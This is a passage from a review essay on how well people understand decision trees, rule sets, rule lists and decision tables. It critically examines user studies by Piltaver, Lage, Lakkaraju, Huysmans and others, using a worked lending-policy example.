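The discover results may also reflect how well readers understood the instructions. In the pilot, only 62.5% of the answers were correct, and readers unexpectedly did better on the questions they rated as harder. Some had misunderstood the task, so they rated the questions as easy and got nearly all of them wrong. Others realised that they didn't know what to do. When both groups were excluded, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.14. The pilot paper recommends clearer instructions, but it is hard to know how much confusion remained in 2016.

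### Question depth

Earlier studies had treated each tree as having a single level of difficulty. Piltaver and colleagues also looked at question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf that a reader must reach to answer the question. On the basic tree, a classify question about an animal that gives milk has a question depth of 1, while a question about a reptile has one of 5.

In the classify task, respondents took significantly longer to answer questions of greater depth in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated them as more difficult in 16 of 18. Question depth had no effect on correctness. Of the properties varied systematically in the first four tasks, question depth most strongly affected time and difficulty.

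Adding leaves also slowed readers down, but only when the question was not trivial. This makes sense if people read only the path they need. The survey's ten-leaf binary tree starts with the same splits as the basic tree and adds detail further down. A reader classifying a milk-giving animal stops after the first split in either tree and has no reason to look at the extra leaves.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), a theoretical paper, also distinguishes the complexity of a whole tree from the number of conditions a reader checks for one case. The pilot's results are consistent with this distinction. Question depth correlated with readers' performance at 0.61 to 0.94 across the four tasks, while the number of leaves correlated with time-to-answer at only 0.42 to 0.66.

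The difference between the two measures was smaller in the validate and discover tasks, where readers often have to look at several branches and the rest of the tree therefore matters more. To check a statement about reptiles, for example, a reader has to find the reptile leaf or leaves and then work out which conditions lead there.

In the explain task, deeper questions take longer partly because readers have to change one menu for each relevant feature. Each menu choice took an estimated 1 to 2.5 seconds in the pilot, so six choices would take 6 to 15 seconds. Every question in the classify task takes one menu choice, so the 13 significant results there are better evidence that depth slows down reading.

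However, the deeper questions also tend to involve less familiar classes. In the basic tree, mammals are at depth 1, birds at depth 2 and fish at depth 3, while amphibians, reptiles, insects and molluscs are at depth 5. The ten-leaf tree has a similar order. Most people will recognise an animal with feathers as a bird without help from a tree, but they may have to think about what makes something a mollusc. Some of the extra time on deep questions could therefore come from unfamiliarity with the classes. To separate the effects of depth and familiarity, a survey could put the same class at different depths in trees of the same size, or replace the class names with meaningless ones.

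If depth is the main cause, the order of the questions in a tree matters a great deal. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top. The basic tree does this fairly well. Of the 101 animals, 41 reach a leaf after one question, 20 after two, 13 after three, and the other 27 after five. The average is about 2.5 questions, half the maximum.

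In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, one participant asked for something similar. They wanted the tree to mark only the branch for their own house. This saves the reader from searching the rest of the tree, though the tree stays the same size.

### Why leaf count predicts the rating of a whole tree

The rate task used 11 trees with 3 to 10 leaves. The survey's largest tree, with 11 leaves, appeared only in the discover task. Piltaver and colleagues averaged each tree's ratings, which ran from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), and correlated the averages with several proxy metrics. Two of these were their own scores c1, which adds up the leaf depths, and c2, which adds up the branching factors on the path to each leaf.

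| Metric | Correlation with mean rating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| c2 | 0.90 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| c1 | 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Depth | 0.57 | −0.05 to 0.87 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 | −0.48 to 0.70 |

The correlations are from the article. The intervals follow from the standard formula for a correlation based on 11 data points.

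The definitions on the rating scale help explain why the number of leaves ranked first. Readers had to judge whether they could remember the tree and explain it to somebody else. Each leaf adds one more outcome to remember, no matter how deep it is or how rarely a case ends there. Answering a single classify question, however, requires following only one path. Leaf count therefore predicts the effort of learning a whole tree, while question depth predicts the effort of answering one question.

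Depth seems to add little to the ratings once the number of leaves is known. Trees with more leaves tend to be deeper, with a correlation of about 0.61 among the 11 trees whose shapes the pilot lists, which match those of the main survey in number and range. If readers cared only about the number of leaves, depth would still correlate with the ratings at roughly 0.97 × 0.61, or 0.59, which is close to the observed 0.57. Readers also directly compared two trees that both had nine leaves and a branching factor of 3, one with a depth of 2 and the other 4. The average preference was only 0.15 on a scale that goes up to 3 in either direction.

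This also explains why c1 did worse than c2. The pilot's two largest trees both have ten leaves, but one is binary and the other has questions with four answers. Their leaf depths add up to 48 and 21, so the binary tree is more than twice as complex by c1. Their c2 scores are much closer, at 96 and 84. Because the ratings followed the number of leaves so closely, readers must have found trees of the same size about equally difficult, and c2 comes nearer to that. When Piltaver and colleagues weighted each leaf in c2 by its share of the animals, the correlation rose to 0.94.

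With only 11 trees, the intervals for the top three metrics (leaves, nodes and c2) overlap, so their order is uncertain. The trees also come in roughly three sizes, with 3 or 4 leaves, 7 leaves, and 9 or 10 leaves. A correlation of 0.97 shows that readers reliably told these sizes apart, but not that they would notice the difference between a tree with 9 leaves and one with 10.

The correlations also use ratings averaged over all readers, which removes most of the disagreement between them. Individual ratings were generally within one level of the average, but on a five-level scale that still allows one person to rate a tree "easy" and another to rate it "difficult". Leaf count is a good predictor of a group's average rating but probably a weaker predictor of any one person's.

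### Names, drawings and negated statements

The compare task tested properties of trees that leaf and node counts don't measure. Readers compared two trees, and the survey scored each answer from 0 for no difference to 3 for "much more comprehensible". Orange and Weka, named in the results, are data-mining programs that draw trees in different styles. Orange adds colour and small pie charts of the classes at each node.

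| Preferred version | Other version | Mean preference (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by Orange | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Drawn by Orange | Drawn by Weka | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left | Branches in random order | 0.56 |

Readers considered the change from plain text to a drawing more important than the change from ten leaves to four. If a researcher shortens an extracted tree but prints it as indented text, the format may reduce its perceived clarity more than the shortening improves it. However, these are opinions about one pair of trees each, and they do not show that people answer faster or more accurately with the version they prefer. Readers had also seen Orange drawings throughout the survey by then, a possible bias noted in the article.

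To compare meaningful names with meaningless ones, the pilot replaced attribute names such as "feathers" with labels such as "Attribute 12", and class names with labels such as "Class 4". Readers could then no longer use what they knew about animals, and they also had to keep track of labels that are hard to remember. Either difficulty could explain the preference for meaningful names.

The layout mattered to fewer people. Almost half saw no difference, 42% preferred the version with shallow branches on the left, and fewer than 10% preferred the random order. Piltaver and colleagues suggest further tests with larger trees and with readers whose language is written from right to left.

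The average can be misleading when readers disagree. Piltaver and colleagues also compared a nine-leaf tree that had three answers per question with its binary version. About 42% of readers saw little or no difference. The rest had a clear preference, but they were split evenly between the two trees, so the average was near zero and could be mistaken for indifference.

Negation had a large effect in the validate task. Readers took longer over statements that contained a negation, rated them as more difficult and made more mistakes. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* reports that this effect was greater than that of a deeper question, more leaves or a higher branching factor, but doesn't say by how much.

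The article advises model builders to avoid negated statements whenever possible. This goes somewhat further than the evidence, because the survey varied the statement readers had to check, not the wording of the tree. The advice is plausible, but it should be tested on models that contain negations themselves.

### What a ceiling effect hides

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that nearly everyone gets nearly everything right. Readers can then score the same on two trees even if one is much easier to read.

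In the classify task, for example, only about 50 of the 2,070 answers were wrong, fewer than two per question. McNemar's test counts the readers who got one of the two compared questions right and the other wrong, and there were very few of them. To reach the 5% level, the exact form of the test needs at least six such readers, all of whom failed on the same question, or ten under the strictest step of the Holm-Bonferroni correction for 18 tests. The share of wrong answers among the 69 readers would therefore have had to rise from zero to about 9%, or about 15% with the correction, when the question became one level deeper.

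The finding that question depth did not affect correctness in this task is therefore weak. A small increase in mistakes, say from 1% to 4%, would have gone unnoticed, yet it could matter to a lender who uses a tree for thousands of decisions.

The validate task has the same problem, with an average of about two wrong answers per question. Readers made more mistakes in the explain task, about six per question, and in the discover task, about fourteen. In all three tasks, correctness fell as question depth increased, but the decline was not statistically significant. Piltaver and colleagues think that more respondents would clarify the trend. More trees would also help for the discover task, since its eight questions covered only four trees.

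Time-to-answer has no such ceiling, which is why it showed differences that correctness did not. Readers can take a few more seconds on a longer path and still get the answer right. Across the survey, correctness stayed constant for questions that took less than about 10 seconds and started to fall for those that took longer. The survey had no time limit; with one, some of the differences in speed would probably have become differences in correctness.

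Readers handled the survey's trees well, so because of this ceiling effect the results also cannot show how many leaves a tree must have before readers start to make frequent mistakes. The pilot's ratings had the same limitation. No tree came close to "very difficult to comprehend", and the researchers concluded that the Zoo data could not produce such a tree.

The familiar subject makes the ceiling effect harder to interpret. If the table describes an animal that has hair and gives milk, a reader can choose "mammal" without looking at the tree. A correct answer may then show knowledge of biology rather than the ability to read a tree. Most readers would have less prior knowledge to help them with an extracted credit model.

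### Larger trees, other subjects and untrained readers

Piltaver and colleagues limit their conclusions to trees of modest complexity. They don't consider the small size of their trees a drawback, because they think people rarely use large ones in practice. But extracted trees can easily be larger than those in the survey. A binary tree at Trepan's limit of 15 questions has 16 leaves, five more than the largest tree in the 2016 survey. Such a tree probably takes longer to learn, but the survey doesn't show how much longer or whether leaf count would still be the best predictor.

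The questions in the trees were also unusually simple, nearly all about whether an animal had some everyday property. Trees for credit or medicine often contain numerical thresholds, and Piltaver and colleagues call for tests in such fields, including insurance and bank loans.

Readers without technical training may struggle with much smaller trees. In *EUCA*, several participants had trouble with a tree that had only two features and two layers, and one said, "I don't really understand this one." Everyone in the 2016 survey had at least some background in computing and had to pass a practice question before each task. Because of that background and instruction, their high scores are a poor guide to how well a loan applicant would understand an unfamiliar diagram.

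*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews the evidence on whether smaller models are always better and calls it limited and conflicting. It cites the 2016 survey for a clear relationship between complexity and interpretability, but also quotes a finding that larger classifiers did not reduce people's understanding of a decision and may have increased it by showing more steps. It also mentions a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a tree-learning algorithm's rules as too short.

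These results conflict less than they seem to. A doctor may understand a short rule but reject it as a bad basis for a diagnosis. The rule would then score well on time-to-answer but poorly on a question about whether the doctor accepts it. The review attributes part of the conflict to studies that don't clearly separate different aspects of interpretability.

There is also some evidence that size is a poor guide to how well readers understand models in different formats. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), readers answered questions at least as accurately with a tree extracted from a random forest as with a much smaller rule list.

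Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, studied tree size by using different decision trees to teach people to identify patients who may have cancer and need further tests. More rules give a learner more knowledge, but too many cause overload. In the experiments, how well people understood a tree correlated with its characteristics. This extends the general idea of the 2016 survey to a medical subject, though learning rules to classify cases is a different task from looking up answers in a diagram.

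Researchers still use the same basic measures. In the *ReShap* (2026) experiment, 50 people used a decision tree to work out which move it would choose in situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a new setting for the classify task. Each person completed four trials, and the experiment recorded response times, correct answers and ratings of trust. All participants used the same tree, so the results cannot show whether a smaller or larger one would have been easier to read.

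## Testing readers on rule sets and rule lists

A reader of a decision tree can follow one path and ignore the rest. A rule set has no path, so the reader has to search it for the rules that apply. The reader has more to search through when there are more rules or the rules are longer. Finding a term also doesn't tell the reader which rule applies if the term occurs in several rules, as "no past default" does in both approval rules of the lending policy.

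A rule set can also define a new concept and use it in later rules. The lender could call applicants "secured" if they have a high income or a guarantor:

- Secured means: high income or guarantor.
- If there is no past default and the applicant is secured, **approve**.
- Otherwise, **refuse**.

This version needs one approval rule instead of two, but the reader has to look up or remember what "secured" means. In a rule list, the reader also has to keep track of the order of the rules.

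### Rules about aliens

Two rounds of experiments by largely the same team tested all of these burdens except order. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited another 900 for the follow-up, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*.

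The researchers wrote the rule sets by hand to resemble the output of a learning algorithm. One version described which foods an alien likes in various settings, and the other described which drugs treat an alien's symptoms. Readers had no prior knowledge of aliens' tastes or diseases, so they had to rely on the rules. Every question concerned a different alien, and a list on the page defined each category, such as which foods count as grains.

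The 2018 experiments used only a verification task. Readers saw the rules, some facts about the alien and a recommended meal or treatment, and said whether the recommendation agreed with the rules. The 2019 experiments added two tasks. In the simulation task, readers chose a suitable food or drug themselves. In the counterfactual task, one fact about the alien changed, for example from "hoarse" to "anxious", and readers said whether this would change the verdict on the recommendation.

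Each round had separate experiments on size, new concepts and repeated terms. The size experiments used rule sets of 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's outcome. The concept experiments introduced one to five new concepts. Half of these rule sets gave each concept a name and its own line, as with "secured" above, and the other half wrote the concept out wherever a rule used it. The repetition experiments varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules, up to five times.

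The size experiments lengthened the rules' outcomes, not their conditions, because readers could scan conditions quickly but had to read outcomes in full. These experiments therefore did not test the number of conditions per rule, the measure most papers use. The concept experiments came closest to testing this, since writing a concept out makes the conditions longer, and readers were faster with the longer conditions. Kodavanti and colleagues cite the 2019 study in favour of short rules, but it supports that claim only indirectly, if at all.

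### What slowed readers down

Both papers report the extra seconds per added line, term, concept or repetition. These figures are hard to compare because an experiment can add eight lines but only three outcome terms. The table therefore shows each figure multiplied by the range that the experiment covered. Effects in bold remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

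| Change to the rule set | 2018, recipes | 2018, clinical | 2019, recipes | 2019, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines | **30 s** | **26 s** | 8 s | **9 s** |
| From 2 to 5 terms in each outcome | 4 s | 5 s | 5 s | **7 s** |
| From 1 to 5 new concepts | **34 s** | **18 s** | **24 s** | **24 s** |
| Concepts named, not written out | **15 s** | **12 s** | **8 s** | **13 s** |
| Terms repeated up to 5 times | **10 s** | 9 s | 3 s | 6 s |

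The last row starts from one occurrence in 2018 and two in 2019. All times are for correct answers only. The text of the 2019 paper reports the significant effects of lines and outcome terms for the recipe version, but in its results the significant p-values are for the clinical version.

In both rounds, new concepts and additional lines slowed readers more than repeated terms did, but the sizes of the effects were less consistent. Each additional line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds in 2018 but only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds in 2019. In the 2018 experiments, going from 2 to 10 lines therefore added about as much time as going from one to five concepts. Concepts had a clearly larger effect only in 2019. The tasks, screening and rule sets all changed between rounds, so it is hard to say which figure would apply to a real model.

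The result for repeated terms is also less certain than it looks. Lage and colleagues conclude that repetition has relatively little effect and suggest that researchers have worried too much about keeping rules separate. But the p-value for the clinical version implies a 95% interval from about 4 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower for three extra repetitions. This interval includes the full slowdown estimated for eight additional lines. In 2018, repetition had a significant effect on time in the recipe version.

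Repeated terms are also different from overlapping rules, although the 2019 paper treats the two as equivalent. For example, the lender could remove the overlap between the two approval rules by adding "income is not high" to the guarantor rule. No applicant would then fit both rules, but income would appear in both. An experiment on repetition therefore can't show whether overlap matters, especially when overlapping rules give different answers.

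The kind of question affected response times as much as most changes to the rules did. In the 2019 study, counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same experiments, suggests that verification took longer because readers first worked out the rules' answer themselves and then compared it with the recommendation.

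### Why named concepts did not help

In both rounds of experiments, readers were 8 to 15 seconds slower with named concepts than with concepts written out in long rules. The researchers had predicted that naming a concept would save time.

Part of the reason is that each named concept adds a line. The rule sets introduced three concepts on average, and at the 2018 rate three more lines would add 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the 12 to 15 seconds observed. At the 2019 rate they would account for only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 seconds observed. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers may prefer to find the answer in one long line rather than look up a definition and then the rule that uses it.

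The comparison between concepts and lines is also uneven. The researchers designed the questions so that readers needed every new concept to reach the answer, whereas an added rule may be irrelevant to the alien being judged, and readers can skip it after a glance. Adding a concept is therefore more like adding a question to a tree's path, while adding a line is more like adding a leaf elsewhere in the tree. Piltaver and colleagues found the same contrast in 2016, when question depth affected reading time more than the number of leaves did.

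The invented subject probably made named concepts look worse than they would with a real one. In one rule set from 2018, an alien that was checking the news or coughing counted as "windy". The name doesn't help readers remember this definition and may mislead them, because the word already has another meaning. By contrast, doctors who read "developmental conditions" in a rule already know what belongs in the category. Lage and colleagues call for further tests with familiar concepts and with concepts that several rules use. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work through a logic program faster.

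The slowdown therefore applies to concepts that are new to readers. For an extracted model, it is a reason to avoid labels that an algorithm invents for its groupings, but not necessarily terms that readers already use at work.

### Correctness, ratings and screening

Making the rules more complex had little effect on correctness. In the 2018 clinical version, two effects remained significant after the correction. Readers made more mistakes when the rules had more lines and fewer when they had more new concepts. The paper describes its accuracy figures as logistic weights, but the reported p-values fit better if the figures are changes in the share of correct answers. On that reading, correctness fell by about 14 percentage points between 2 and 10 lines and rose by about 17 points between 1 and 5 concepts.

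Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may lead people to think more slowly and carefully, which could explain the improvement. But the 2019 experiments did not reproduce either effect, and none of their changes to the rules significantly affected correctness.

The odds of a correct answer were lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions in every 2019 experiment, although the difference was not significant in the clinical experiment on new concepts. In the two experiments on size, the odds for counterfactual questions were about a fifth to a quarter as high. Lage and colleagues argue that future studies could save money by using only the simulation task, because the types of complexity ranked in the same order for each task. The simulation task alone may be enough to find out which of two rule sets is easier, but it would overestimate how often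 readers can say what would change a decision, as the classify task did in the tree survey.

The instructions help explain why complexity affected how long readers took but not how many mistakes they made. Readers in both studies were told to put accuracy first and speed second. In pilot studies, a time limit made answers much less accurate because people guessed when time was running out.

Screening probably hid further mistakes. The researchers analysed only people who had answered a full set of practice questions correctly, and they also removed a few who took a very long break. This left 452 of the 600 participants in 2018 and 367 of the 900 in 2019. The practice questions removed people who were rushing for the money, but also people who found rule sets hard, who are the most likely to make mistakes with ten lines or five new concepts. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were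 difficult for lay readers. Most of those who remained lived in the United States or Canada, and more than half had a bachelor's degree.

The 2018 screening was also easier to pass by luck. Readers had to answer all three practice questions correctly or, failing that, both of two further questions. If these were yes-or-no questions like the scored ones, someone guessing every answer had about a one-in-three chance of passing. The 2019 practice questions included a simulation question, which is harder to guess. Some of the differences between the two rounds may therefore come from the better screening in 2019.

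Readers' ratings mostly followed their response times. In the 2019 study, readers rated rule sets as harder to use when they had more lines, longer outcomes or more new concepts. Going from one to five new concepts raised difficulty ratings by 0.7 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale, and going from 2 to 10 lines raised them by about 0.4. Repetition didn't significantly affect these ratings, although it had lowered satisfaction in both versions of the 2018 study. Lage and colleagues warn that the link between ratings and time may be specific to paid online work, where answering faster means a higher hourly wage.

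*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* describes a user study of a model for radiotherapy risk in breast cancer. Participants judge the model's output shown as raw rules, as a radar chart of contributing factors, and as a list of factors with percentages. This measures how useful people find each display. But the displays also differ in how they weight and group the information, so a preference for the chart would not show that the rules are hard to follow.

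### Why a rule taken out of a list misleads

The alien experiments used only rule sets, so they did not test how rule order affects understanding. In the lending policy's rule list, line 3 approves applicants with a guarantor. Someone who reads only that line will be wrong about those with a past default. If all combinations of the three features are equally common, that is half of the applicants with a guarantor. Line 3 then decides only a quarter of all applicants with a guarantor, because lines 1 and 2 have already decided the rest.

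The danger is greater when a reader has to describe a whole class. If asked who gets a loan, a careless reader of the list might combine lines 2 and 3 and answer "anyone with a high income or a guarantor". This covers six of the eight possible combinations, but the lender refuses three of those six because of a past default. A reader of the rule set can answer correctly by copying the two approval rules.

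In *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford answered questions about a model for diagnosing six diseases. Each student saw either a rule set from the paper's new method or a rule list from an existing algorithm, Bayesian Decision Lists. In ten true-or-false questions, students read some facts about a patient and judged whether these were enough to be certain of a diagnosis. For two further questions, they wrote a description of the patients with a particular disease, and two people independently marked each description as right or wrong.

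| Task | Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Mean time | 28 s | 36 s |
| Written description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| Written description | Mean time | 113 s | 397 s |
| Written description | Mean length | 31 words | 121 words |

The most common mistakes with the list were the ones to expect from the lending example. Students described a rule without excluding the cases that earlier rules had covered. Some described one disease in terms of another, writing for instance that patients without lung cancer probably had depression. With both formats, students also overlooked some of the rules for a disease.

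The times and lengths for written descriptions come only from correct answers. Judging by the standard errors, the markers probably agreed on about 40 descriptions per format, so the 397-second figure for the list probably comes from about seven answers. The difference in correctness, 81% against 17%, is much more reliable because it is far too large to be likely due to chance, even with so few students.

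Part of the gap may come from how the answers were marked. In a rule set, a patient may fit two rules that name different diseases. *No silver bullet*, an article on explaining interpretable models, points out that rules with such conflicts do not, strictly speaking, define a classifier. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a tie-breaking rule for conflicts and a default answer for patients whom no rule covered. Across their data sets, the tie-breaking rule or the default decided between 14% and 22% of cases. But the published marking guidelines require only a correct account of the rules for the disease and do not mention ties. Students with the rule set could apparently get full marks without considering conflicts, while students with the list lost marks if they ignored earlier rules.

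The advantage also depends on whether the class has rules of its own. The rule set in the study had at least one rule for each disease. The lending rule set has none for refusals, so a reader describing the refused applicants would have to work out which applicants fail both approval rules. The rule list has a rule for one group of them, "if there is a past default, refuse". Many extracted rule sets describe only one class, like the five rules for bad applicants that Mues and colleagues extracted in 2004, so a test on such a model might favour the set for one class and the list for the other.

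*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) partly repeated the 2016 result in a smaller study. Its 33 participants each answered five questions about rules extracted from a neural network that predicted depression. Readers of a rule set got 89.2% right and took 231 seconds per question on average, while readers of a rule list got 83.7% right and took 369 seconds. The participants were divided among three formats, with about 11 readers each, so the gap in correctness amounts to about three answers. The difference in time is more convincing. The study used the same two algorithms as the 2016 study and shares two authors with it, so it is not an independent replication.

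### Separating order from size

All of these comparisons used sets and lists from different algorithms, which differ in more than rule order. In the 2016 study, the rule set for the medical data had 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions. The list had 11 rules with an average of 8.5 conditions, but this average counts the conditions of all earlier rules as part of each rule. If the rules were of similar length, the list had only about 1.4 written conditions per rule, or roughly 16 in total, compared with 38 for the set. The set was probably the longer text, so its advantage is unlikely to come from having fewer written conditions.

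The arrangement of the rules is harder to rule out. In the paper's printed examples, the set keeps all rules for the same disease together, while the list scatters the rules for depression over three separate lines. A reader who has to describe depression can find everything in one place in the set. A list can't always be regrouped without changing its answers, so the scattering is partly a result of order. But testing a set with its rules shuffled would show how much the grouping contributed.

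Wang (2017), in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*, tested readers on models from five methods. One was the paper's own method, MARS, which allows several values in one condition, such as "state is California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon". Wang sent an online quiz to 70 undergraduates in a machine-learning course, who received credit for participating, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. Each student saw one model from each method, all trained to predict credit-card defaults, and used it to classify two cases. The recorded time covered both learning to read the model and classifying the cases.

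| Method | Order of rules, according to Wang | Mean conditions | Mean features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | Any | 10 | 5 | Fastest, joint most accurate |
| Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists | Fixed | 15 | 10 | Third fastest, least accurate |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | Any | 17 | 8 | Second fastest, joint most accurate |
| Ripper | Any | 23 | 12 | More than twice as slow as MARS |
| CBA | Any | 35 | 6 | More than twice as slow as MARS |

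The rule list had the second-fewest conditions but the lowest accuracy, so size alone doesn't explain the mistakes. Wang suggests that the "else if" structure made the list harder to understand. Time was more closely related to size, since the two methods with the most conditions took the longest.

This fits the 2016 result but is more surprising, because a reader who classifies a single case with a list can start at the top and stop at the first rule that applies, without working out any exclusions. Students may have kept reading and chosen a later rule that also seemed to fit, but the published results don't include an analysis of their mistakes.

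The labels in the table are also questionable. Wang describes the rules from CBA, an early method that builds classifiers from frequent patterns, as unordered, but Lakkaraju and colleagues treated them as an ordered list in 2016. The same rules can give different answers as a set than as a list. If CBA's rules were ordered, the quiz compared two ordered models with three unordered ones, and only one of the ordered models had the lowest accuracy.

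The average of 10 conditions for MARS also understates how much text the students saw, because one condition can group several values. According to Wang, a single rule with four states and two marital statuses replaces eight ordinary rules. MARS also used the fewest features, so the quiz can't show whether its grouped values, fewer features or shorter rules helped readers.

The same problem affects comparisons between rules and other formats, such as the 2017 test in which readers did at least as well with an extracted tree as with a much smaller rule list. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to write one policy as both a set and a list, as with the lending policy, and ask the same questions about each. The two versions would still differ in length, but readers' mistakes could no longer come from one algorithm learning a more complicated policy than the other.

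## Decision tables, trees and rules compared

Trees, rule lists and decision tables are easier to compare fairly than rule sets and rule lists from different algorithms. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a literature review, treats the three formats as essentially equivalent in what they can express. Researchers can generally convert one into another and then test readers on the same logic in each format.

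Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that readers did better with decision tables than with trees or rules, but several other experiments favoured trees. Differences in the tasks, the kind of table, the readers' training or the way the researchers measured understanding could explain the disagreement.

### Contracting a table

A full decision table has one column for every combination of answers. For the lending policy, this means eight columns:

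| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| High income | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Guarantor | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Outcome** | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve | approve | approve | refuse |

Two columns can merge if they have the same outcome and differ in only one yes-or-no condition, because that condition doesn't affect the outcome in those cases. Columns 1 and 2 differ only in the guarantor, so they merge, and so do columns 3 and 4. The two merged columns then differ only in income, so they merge into a single column that covers everyone with a past default. Columns 5 and 6 also merge, but columns 7 and 8 have different outcomes and stay separate, so the contracted table has four columns.

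The order of the rows affects how far a table can shrink. Mues and colleagues allowed only merges that kept the columns in lexicographic order, in which the answers in lower rows change before those in the rows above. With this restriction, a table is a decision tree drawn as a grid, and each column corresponds to a leaf. If the guarantor is in the top row, the lending table has five columns, just as the tree that starts with the guarantor has five leaves. Of the six possible row orders, the two with past defaults at the top give four columns, and the other four orders give five columns.

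Mues and colleagues give a similar example with three conditions: whether the applicant owns property, how long they have been a client and how much they have saved. The full table has eight columns and contracts to five. When savings move to the top row, it contracts to four.

The size of the full table is the product of the number of values each condition can take:

columns = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

With k yes-or-no conditions, a full table has 2ᵏ columns, so three conditions give 8 columns and ten give 1,024. The table for the Benelux bank had six conditions with two values and one, the purpose of the loan, with three, which gives 2⁶ × 3 = 192 columns. The same researchers also extracted rules from a network trained on German credit data, and contraction reduced the full table for those rules from 6,600 columns to 11.

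Contraction does not always help this much. If a lender approved every applicant who met an odd number of conditions, changing any one answer would change the outcome, so no two columns could merge.

Tables also grow downwards, because each condition adds a row across every column. The contracted Benelux table has 7 conditions and 14 columns, which makes 98 cells above the outcomes, and 29 of them contain only a dash. The five rules it represents contain 20 conditions in total.

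Some repetition can remain after contraction. In the Benelux table, a block of four columns appears twice, once for cash loans of up to 12 months and once for second-hand cars. The two blocks lead to the same outcomes but cannot merge, because they differ in the purpose and the term of the loan. Mues and colleagues also drew the policy as a decision diagram, a kind of tree in which separate branches can rejoin, so the repeated block appears only once. The tree had 12 questions and the diagram had 9, while for the German data both had 8. It is an open question whether readers find rejoining branches easier to follow than a repeated block.

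### Four formats in one experiment

Huysmans and colleagues tested decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. Propositional rules are if-then rules with a separate condition on each feature. Oblique rules compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold.

The whole lending policy fits into one oblique rule. An applicant gets one point for a high income and one for a guarantor, and loses two points for a past default. The lender approves anyone with a total of at least 1. No policy can have fewer rules, but the reader has to do arithmetic to apply this one. The reader also has to work out that a past default always leads to refusal, because an applicant with a default can reach a total of 0 at most.

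The decision tables were single-hit, and the participants were students with little experience of such models. They classified new cases and answered logical questions, such as whether a model supports a given statement. Huysmans and colleagues recorded whether each answer was correct, how long it took and how confident the participant was. Tables did significantly better on all three measures. In a vote after the test, participants also clearly preferred tables for ease of use. The abstract does not report how large these differences were.

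According to the design paper for *Comprehensibility of classification trees*, participants in this 2011 experiment answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger. They could also tell which questions were difficult, so their confidence gave some information about the task. The 2016 tree survey, by contrast, found no significant effect of question depth on correctness.

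Logical questions were considerably harder than classifying a case. In the 2016 tree survey, explaining a classification was also considerably harder than classifying, but checking a statement was barely harder. How hard a logical question is probably depends a good deal on the statement and on how many parts of the model it concerns.

The advantage of tables may come from giving each condition its own row. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether anyone with a past default can get a loan. In the tree that starts with the guarantor, the question about defaults appears on two branches, and the auditor has to find both. In a table with the same order of conditions, all the answers about defaults are in one row. In a single-hit table, the reader can also stop at the first column that fits an applicant, because no other column can fit the same applicant. Mues and colleagues add that such a table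 makes it easy to check for missing cases and contradictions.

The four researchers who wrote the 2004 paper, which predicted that tables would be faster and less prone to error than rules, also co-wrote the 2011 study. A replication by researchers with no stake in decision tables would strengthen the 2011 result, though the shared authorship doesn't make it wrong.

### Experiments with other tasks and measures

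Programmers used decision tables and trees long before anyone extracted them from neural networks. In their 1986 paper *Structured tools and conditional logic*, Vessey and Weber compared both with structured English, which is text with if-then-else statements laid out like a program. They distinguished two steps in a programmer's work, "taxonomizing", or identifying the conditions that lead to each action, and "sequencing", or turning the result into a linear series of program statements.

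The participants were 124 volunteers who studied information systems or computer science. In one experiment, they read a description of some conditional logic and wrote it down in one of the three formats. In another, they converted logic already written in one of the formats into COBOL, a programming language for business software. A third experiment combined the two steps. Vessey and Weber counted errors and measured time.

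Trees did best for taxonomizing, followed by structured English and then tables. For sequencing, trees and structured English did equally well, and both beat tables. Tables came last in both steps, the opposite of the 2011 result.

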